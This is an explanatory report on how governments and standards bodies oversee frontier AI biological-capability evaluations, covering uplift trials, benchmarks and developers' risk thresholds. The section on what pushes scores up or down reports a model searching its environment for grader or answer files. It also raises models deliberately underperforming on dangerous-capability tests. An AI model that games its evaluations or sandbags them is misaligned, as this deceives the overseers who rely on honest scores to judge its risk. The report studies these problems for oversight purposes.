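# Government and Standards-Body Oversight of Biological-Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

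## What is being overseen, and what oversight can consist of

Companies that build the most capable AI models test how much those models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company usually designs the tests, runs them and decides what the scores mean for the model's release. Oversight here means anything public authorities and standards organisations do to see, check or respond to the results. The first practical question is who outside the company learns the results, and when.

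OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological misuse, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered a final report on 13 November. The public had to wait for OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Pages 7 to 22 of the card cover biological capabilities (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December. SecureBio has no public authority and could test the model early because OpenAI gave it access. Whether a government learns as much, or as soon, depends on agreements and laws that differ between countries.

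### The model, the test and the word "uplift"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the boundary moves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed figure for a model's size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). A definition without fixed figures suits researchers but is awkward for legislators, because a company has to know in advance whether a duty applies to it. Laws therefore use measurable criteria, such as training compute and the developer's revenue. A small specialised model could matter a great deal for biology without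 meeting either threshold.

A biological-capability evaluation tests how far a model could help a person obtain, make, modify or use a harmful biological agent. The British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025, set out the usual techniques in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Testers give the model sets of questions and score its answers. Domain experts probe the model and try to break its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Some studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Others test the model as an agent that plans and uses software over many steps.

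Uplift, the field's central term, is the improvement in a person's performance with the model over the same person's performance with other resources, usually the internet. Since nobody can attempt the same task afresh under both conditions, researchers compare groups. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a task with the internet alone, and 15 of another 50 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, and a summary can leave quite a different impression depending on which number it gives.

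Usage is looser than this definition suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. This caution is fair, because in 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute noted that models at the time were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. Their definition includes no comparison group. They also want evaluators to report uplift separately for different kinds of user, since a lone novice and a state weapons programme start with very different skills and resources. An official who reads "no significant uplift" in a company's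 summary learns little without knowing who the participants were and what they had to work with.

Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add classifiers, separate programs that read the traffic and block some of it. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained or set not to refuse, so that testers can measure its ability without these safeguards. In SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, one task measured whether the model could get past the screening software that DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders. With production safeguards on, the model refused every request. The version with no biological safeguards, which SecureBio calls "railfree", scored 69.8%. An evaluator with access only to the production version would have learned that the safeguards held on this task, but not how capable the model was without them.

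A helpful-only model is also dangerous to share, for the same reason. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could misuse the model, and that outsiders who study its safeguards learn how to defeat them. The paper argues that developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure reading rooms, as other industries do. Still, developers have the most reason to restrict the access that makes an outside test informative.

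### Observing, evaluating, compelling, acting

"Oversight" can refer to any of four powers, and public discussion often runs them together.

Observing means reading or receiving results, as a member of the public does with a system card or a ministry might with a confidential file. The observer depends on what the company chose to measure and share. Under Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, but the company decides which information is relevant.

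Evaluating a model means testing it oneself. Charnock and colleagues classify evaluators' access by how deep it goes into the model, how much the developer tells them about the model, and how long they have. Outsiders often get little of all three, such as days for work that they would want weeks for. An evaluator needs either the developer's consent or a law that grants access to test a model before release, but anyone can test the public version afterward. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, covertly tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026, though on bombs and power grids and not on biology, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

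To compel is to demand results or access by law. A duty to hand over existing test reports does not oblige the company to run any particular test, and neither a duty to report nor a duty to test gives officials access to the model.

Acting means restricting a model or fining its developer, and it matters what triggers the power to do so. A law may let an agency fine a company for failing to file a report or for filing a false one, but give the agency no authority over the model, even if a truthful report about it is alarming.

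A hypothetical case shows how oversight powers can be split between bodies. A company called Larch is two weeks from releasing a model. The testing institute in its home country has a voluntary agreement with Larch and receives a helpful-only version. The institute's virologists find that the model corrects the mistakes that stopped novices in last year's tests, and they tell Larch. Larch's scientists disagree. They place the model below the company's capability threshold, the level of ability at which Larch has promised to add safeguards or hold a model back, and Larch releases it on schedule. The institute can evaluate the model, but it cannot delay the release or demand the internal trial data that might explain the disagreement, and its agreement with Larch forbids it to publish. Abroad, where Larch sells the same model, a regulator can require the company's risk report and fine Larch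 if the report is missing or false. The regulator employs no virologists. The report it receives concludes that the model did not cross the threshold, and because the report is complete and honest, the regulator has no grounds for a fine. The institute's doubts never reach the regulator, even though everyone has followed the rules.

A body without legal power can still influence a developer through persuasion. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in SecureBio's screening task, where earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. This does not show what a developer would do if a finding called for cancelling a launch.

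### Why biology is hard to oversee

A high score on a biology test may be a warning, a selling point or both. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research organisation, calls biology "a dual-use endeavor" because the capabilities that might cause harm are also useful for developing medicines. Chan and colleagues note that weapons work and ordinary research use so much of the same material and equipment that it is difficult to tell misuse from legitimate science. Meta responded to this problem in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) by keeping separate sets of tests: public ones, private ones for dual-use capabilities, and private ones for workflows that "directly map to harmful biological agents" or to deliberate stand-ins for those agents.

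Publishing an evaluation can also create an information hazard, meaning information that may do harm when shared. A full account of a biological evaluation would show an attacker which steps a model can help with and how the testers phrased their requests, so researchers withhold some details. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) released two example evaluations and keeps the full set of 107 under restricted access. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on biological tasks, left out the prompt for evading DNA screening. It also weighed what it calls an attention hazard, the chance that publishing such work draws notice to dangerous capabilities.

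*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns, however, that too much secrecy can obstruct public-health preparedness and independent safety research. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that concealing the evidence would hold back governance. This seems a sensible compromise, but it makes a company's claims harder to check in the usual scientific way, by having someone else repeat the experiment. A public body that can receive and safely store the sensitive material is therefore more useful here than in a field where anyone can replicate the work. Such a body may not be much more open than the company, though. The UK AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and aims to publish only a selection of its results.

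Some of the relevant knowledge is unavailable to companies. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Data on how states use AI is often classified, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and researchers who study weapons assistance too directly risk violating security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. They often use benign proxy tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue about how well those tasks represent the harmful ones. As a result, a developer that knows its model thoroughly may have only a rough idea of the threat, and the officials who understand the threat may never have used the model without its safeguards.

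Laboratory studies are also slow, because people have to be recruited, trained in safety and given time at the bench, and cells take time to grow. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra was released publicly 22 days after SecureBio first had access to it. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2026, describe a randomised trial in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks with models from mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier uplift studies quickly became outdated as models improved. Guerra adds that testing the whole path from a question to an attack is very hard, and that evaluators "rely on these snapshots".

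An attacker who gets information from a model still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Governments can intervene at those steps too, for instance by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. These steps are also why the size of the problem is disputed. Some experts think the practical barriers are still high for novices, in which case an alarming test score indicates less danger than it seems to.

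### Where the arrangements began, and who takes part

Governments first addressed the issue jointly at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union singled out biotechnology as an area of special concern, gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing, and called for public-sector capability. Eleven countries and the leading companies also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Britain launched its institute at the summit, and the United States and Singapore set up testing bodies in the same period, as the Center for AI Safety describes in *National Institutions for AI Safety*. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks,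 including the risk of AI helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons (*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, UK government). Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate" (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). All of this was voluntary, and progress on the thresholds has been slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists practical thresholds for biological and chemical risk as something researchers need to work out.

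Four kinds of body now take part, including testing institutes and regulators. A testing institute employs scientists who evaluate models, typically by agreement with the developer. When the UK government set up its institute, it wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. A regulator administers a law and can compel or act as far as that law allows, even if none of its staff could run a biological test.

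A standards body brings experts together to write agreed documents on how to do something, such as conduct or report an evaluation. It holds none of the four powers, but its documents gain force when a law, a contract or a regulator refers to them. Existing documents leave room for more detailed standards on outside evaluators' access. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify what this means in practice. AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments against which SecureBio reviewed its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra, calls for "sufficient technical access", which leaves much the same question open.

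An accredited assessor is an outside organisation that checks whether a product, process or company meets stated requirements, after another body has confirmed that the assessor is competent to do so. This check, called conformity assessment, is routine in many industries. It depends on someone first writing requirements precise enough to check.

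## What biological tests measure and how much they can show

A test of a model's biological ability can take an afternoon of computing or eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 volunteers. The shorter tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but scoring well on them is very different from making a pathogen. Realistic tests are closer to that work but need far more time and people. An official who reads that a model "outperformed experts" needs to know which kind of test was used.

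### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not use language models or ask colleagues. The table compares their score with those of novices and models.

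| Who answered | Fully correct answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| Expert virologists | about 22% | Hindustan Times |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| Leading model when the test came out in 2025 | 43.8% | Chan and colleagues |
| Latest models in May 2026 | 55–61% | Hindustan Times |

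A regulator can infer from a high score that the model has practical knowledge that even specialists often lack. The score does not show whether a novice could ask the right question or carry out the advice, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A low score may be more useful, provided the testers tried hard to get a high one, because a model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment is unlikely to coach a beginner through one.

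Few leading models still score low. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on a related set of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The expert reference score was 31%, and the weakest model scored 48.3%. A rule that required safeguards once a model beat the experts would apply to all 13 and so would not distinguish between them. Question sets also change. SecureBio issued a second version of the virology test, with 279 questions, in July 2026, so a score from this autumn may not be comparable with one from the spring.

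The British government's own tests produced similar results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that a model first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that the best models have since exceeded them by up to 60%. The expert baseline for biology was 38%, so a relative gain of 60% there would mean a score of about 61%. The experts had doctorates in chemistry or biology, or experience that UK AISI considered equivalent, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Outscoring this group is different from outscoring virologists in their own specialities, but a summary could describe either result as "better than experts".

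### Protocols, agents and red teams

In a long-form task, the model or a person using it writes out a whole laboratory procedure, and specialists grade it for accuracy and completeness. In late 2024, models first produced protocols that UK AISI's assessors considered accurate, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch) with models than with the internet. This is stronger evidence than a quiz score because the protocol has to be coherent from start to finish, but it still only shows what people can write down. UK AISI has also found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", but its methods are confidential, so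 outsiders would struggle to check how hard those tasks were.

Expert graders are expensive, so some developers use language models to grade answers. Reflection did this for World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-response questions on which biologists with doctorates averaged under 14%. Three models voted on whether each answer met a marking scheme written by specialists. All three were also among the 13 models being tested. This overlap may not have affected the ranking, but a regulator should ask whether it did.

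Agent tasks give the model software, a goal and time to work alone. In one part of ABC-Bench, the agent receives a DNA sequence and must divide it into shorter pieces that a manufacturer could make and a laboratory could rejoin. A program checks the length, number and overlaps of the pieces, and whether they reproduce the original exactly. Reflection's model, Beam, passed in 23 of 28 completed attempts and solved all ten sequences at least once. Chan and colleagues report that every agent in the original ABC-Bench study beat the median expert on this kind of design work. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. A regulator can infer from such a result that an attacker no longer needs a specialist for that step, although ten sequences are a small sample and the step is one of many.

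Agents do worse where the evidence is messy. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked which experiment to run next. (LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions, is unrelated.) The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI says it built its own set of 100 tasks on raw laboratory data because existing benchmarks rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work.

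In red-teaming, specialists take the role of an attacker. Anthropic asked biology experts to use its Mythos model to draw up a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent, and other experts judged the plans. Hindustan Times reports that even the best plans were flawed, and that the model tended to elaborate on unworkable ideas when it should have advised against them. One evaluator found that it proposed steps "which would actually guarantee failure". Red-teaming can reveal dangers and weaknesses that test writers didn't anticipate, but it doesn't produce a rate that officials can compare across models, because the results depend heavily on who the specialists were and how long they worked.

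### Adding a control group

Red-teaming shows what people did with a model, but not how much the model helped them. Controlled uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't. Early studies found little uplift. In OpenAI's trial with 100 participants, access to GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

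Results changed with the models of 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under just one of these conditions.

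The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. The gain is large either way, but multiplying a success rate by 4.16 will overstate it.

The assisted novices also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On one long virology task, however, the models made no measurable difference. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. Uplift depends heavily on what the control group starts with, and a tester could deliberately lower the measured uplift by handing out good textbooks.

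Reflection ran a smaller human trial with 2026 models for its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference, and the other nine averaged about 1.1. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The scores suggest that five hours with either model leaves most beginners far from a workable plan. But the trial could not measure the uplift from either model because it had no internet-only group for comparison.

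### A laboratory trial, worked through

In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti explains what led to the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that ability in the laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and Righetti was a senior author.

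*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus as a stand-in. They received no protocols and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

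The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The published rates are 5.2% of the 77 people with models and 6.6% of the 76 without, which correspond to four and five people. Taken at face value, the resulting risk ratio of 0.79 means that the models made success about a fifth less likely. But two more successes in the model group, a difference that chance could produce, would have raised the ratio to about 1.2 and reversed the conclusion.

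The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and their sample was large enough to detect a gap of that size. It was too small for the rates they saw. If the models truly doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the model group, or nine or ten people, would be expected to finish. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only about 36% of the time, so "no significant difference" can't be taken as proof of safety.

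Several secondary results favour the model group, but they are weak evidence of danger. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group (53 people) succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (42 people), a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that assistance multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and reduced success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one fixed in advance. A fair reading is that models from mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's success on tasks like these, but may have helped somewhat.

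Why the models didn't help more is still in dispute. One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute more of the result to the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. Laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task showed that many participants had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. The trial had counted 56 model users as requesting the correct fragments, but only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so a lack of practical skill may explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

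The 41% is probably an upper bound, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been more capable. The reanalysis still matters for oversight, because a developer can fix bad advice more easily than a user's poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in their advice, but no one has yet shown that novices succeed more often with the newer models. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. Four frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the first trial.

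### What pushes a score up or down

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while the assisted novices scored 25.3%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with model access never uploaded an image, although the work included judging cells by eye. Heavier use did not help, which suggests that participants lacked skill with the tools, not just time. A malicious user who is skilled with AI could do better than these averages.

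Scores also depend on the number of attempts. On the ABC-Bench task of getting a DNA sequence past screening software, Beam averaged 27.9%, but taking its best attempt out of three for each sequence raised the score to 51.6%. Which number is more realistic depends on whether the attacker could recognise the best attempt. Reilly and colleagues also found that agents sometimes failed to use knowledge they had, which one-sentence hints were enough to reveal.

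Refusals also lower scores. Reflection counted any failure to give the right answer on the virology test as an error, so a model that declined to answer would score the same as one that didn't know. Reflection did separate refusals from wrong answers on World-Class Biology, where leaving out refusals raised Beam's accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. Testers can avoid the problem by using a helpful-only version of the model. Refusals in a test are also weak evidence that safeguards would stop a determined user. In the novice study, 89.6% of the people with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards.

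Leaked questions raise scores. Some novices found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Models can also score higher if the questions were in their training data. Keeping the questions secret protects against this.

The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test. When Reflection reviewed the records of its agent tasks, it found that several models had speculated about the grading and that some had searched their computing environment for information about it. Beam had looked for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. None of the searches found anything useful. In the screening task, though, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would check only whether the DNA got past the screen and would not try to reconstruct the original. It submitted plans on that basis and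 got little or no credit, so its score partly reflects a wrong assumption about the grading. A regulator would worry more about a model that deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous abilities in order to appear safe. Reflection's account of its biological tasks describes no such case, but a low score alone could not rule one out.

### Do the scores track danger?

Sceptics argue from history that a lack of skill may not be what prevents biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If tens of thousands of people already have the skills and almost none of them attack anyone, a test of skill may measure the wrong thing.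 David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, notes that most people do not want to commit terrorism.

The tests also don't measure whether someone could carry out an attack. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin, a chemical weapon, but released it so ineptly on the Tokyo subway that it killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds. No test question about cell culture would have predicted that failure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, says that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

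The usual reply to the argument from history is that few people in the past had both the skill and the motive for an attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that powerful models could change that by giving expertise to malicious people who would never have completed a doctorate. On this view, a long record without attacks is poor evidence of what will happen once expertise is easy to get. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood, and models that are good at logistics might have helped the cult with the part it got wrong. If so, tests that cover only laboratory work may understate the danger. The objection that models give bad advice weakens as they make fewer mistakes.

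The sceptics seem right that no score converts directly into a probability of attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed opinion, not measurement, but it suggests that they would treat a large laboratory effect as evidence of higher risk while expecting other barriers to limit the increase substantially.

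No public experiment has tested whether AI helps people make a virus or bacterium that causes disease, and the Biological Weapons Convention limits how directly anyone could test this. No study has examined whether a model could help someone keep an agent viable long enough to weaponise it at scale. Joe Torres, another senior author of the laboratory trial, says the field also lacks good data on whether experienced bench scientists or people who are very good at using AI gain most. Most published trials recruited novices. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates worked faster and produced better protocols with its models than with the internet alone, but every protocol still contained a critical error.

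## How developers' own risk frameworks use the results, and their limits

Most leading developers decide what a test score means for a model under a frontier safety framework, a policy they write and publish themselves that links levels of capability to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023 with what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model became able to help create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

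### From a score to a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets out the steps for handling evaluation results, such as if a new Gemini model scored far above its predecessor on virology questions. Google's staff have already identified the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need, which they call the critical capability level. They have also set an alert threshold slightly below that level, to warn them that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

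If the new model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level. If they find that it is still far off and the risk is acceptable, Google can move the alert threshold. If they find that the model has reached the critical level, staff build safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, then test them by trying to break them. They also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's "appropriate governance function" decides whether the release can go ahead. The public reads about this later in the model card.

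The high score started this process, but people at Google decided whether the model had reached the level and whether the safeguards were good enough. Google does not name the body that made the final decision.

Other companies are more specific about who is responsible, and everyone they name works for the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on the company's risk assessment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives that judgement to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who assign a risk level based on tests that usually use a version of the model without safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards to senior management.

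### What the thresholds say

The table compares the biological thresholds of five developers. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, and "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production in its policy. The xAI entry comes from the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| Developer and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
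|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use existing kinds of weapon | CB-2: the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | Critical: the model enables experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or carries out the whole process without people |
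| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracked level: help to actors with low to medium resources creates a material risk of significant harm | Critical level: help to the same actors adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, version 2 | High: releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Critical: developing it could do so, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
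| xAI, June 2026 | None stated | None stated |

What the two columns measure differs from row to row. Anthropic and OpenAI move from novices and known weapons to experts and new weapons. Google keeps the same kind of attacker and raises the amount of harm. Meta lists three outcomes, ranging from the spread of known medium-impact weapons among less skilled people to new biological weapons made by experts, and then asks how much the model contributes to any of them.

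These differences could change how companies classify the same finding. For example, a model might give a well-funded team of scientists a large head start in producing a known, high-impact agent but offer beginners little help. Meta would probably rate it High, because one of its scenarios describes such a team. Neither of Google's levels would apply, since both concern attackers with low to medium resources. At Anthropic, the model would fall between CB-1, which covers people with basic training, and CB-2, which covers new weapons. An official who learned that no company's threshold had been crossed could easily miss this model.

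The baselines for measuring uplift also differ. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past is sensible because if each new model were compared with its predecessor, a series of small increases in uplift might never count as a large one. But a laboratory trial whose control group uses today's internet does not exactly match any of these baselines.

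### Two close calls

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI explained in the system card that it was treating the model as High in biology as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for a High model. Under its framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

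Outsiders could read OpenAI's reasons and try the public version to see what it refused, but they could not check how capable the model was without safeguards. This mattered less than usual because OpenAI had already assumed the more dangerous level of capability. If that assumption was wrong, the main harm was that legitimate biologists met unnecessary refusals. It was more important for outside testers to check whether the safeguards were strong enough.

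Anthropic reached the opposite decision about Mythos 5. In its June 2026 system card, the company stated that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. To cross CB-2, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use it to design and deploy an agent that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because a model could save such a team months of work without replacing the specialist.

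The decision is harder to assess because Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, about two weeks before it published the card. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company terms, describes the earlier wording as focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under that wording, it would have been harder to report significant uplift to well-resourced actors and still conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, and the company says in its changelog that it made the change to track the threat more closely. The change is defensible, because almost any good research assistant helps a team of experts, so a threshold based on help alone might catch models that add little danger. But Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, and it revised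 and applied it within a few weeks.

An outsider can compare the two wordings and read the conclusion, but cannot repeat the tests on the model without safeguards or see all the criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic keeps a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger protections, and shares it only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute. A government tester with that list could check the decision much better than the public could.

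The decision also affects what governments learn. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, write recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats, and share them with policymakers. It also plans to extend its existing biological protections to more kinds of use, but it does not promise to delay the release.

### Loose wording, and the trouble with numbers

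The thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "material", which people can apply very differently to the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and quoted the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". On safeguards, the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for a High model.

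Developers reply that fixed scores go out of date. In a February draft framework, for example, xAI (2025) gave the limit on the Virology Capabilities Test as "X%", with 15% as an example value. The leading model scored almost three times that when the test came out the same year, so a 15% limit would not have distinguished between leading models. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, saying they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It has since relied on a reasoned case about what a model can do.

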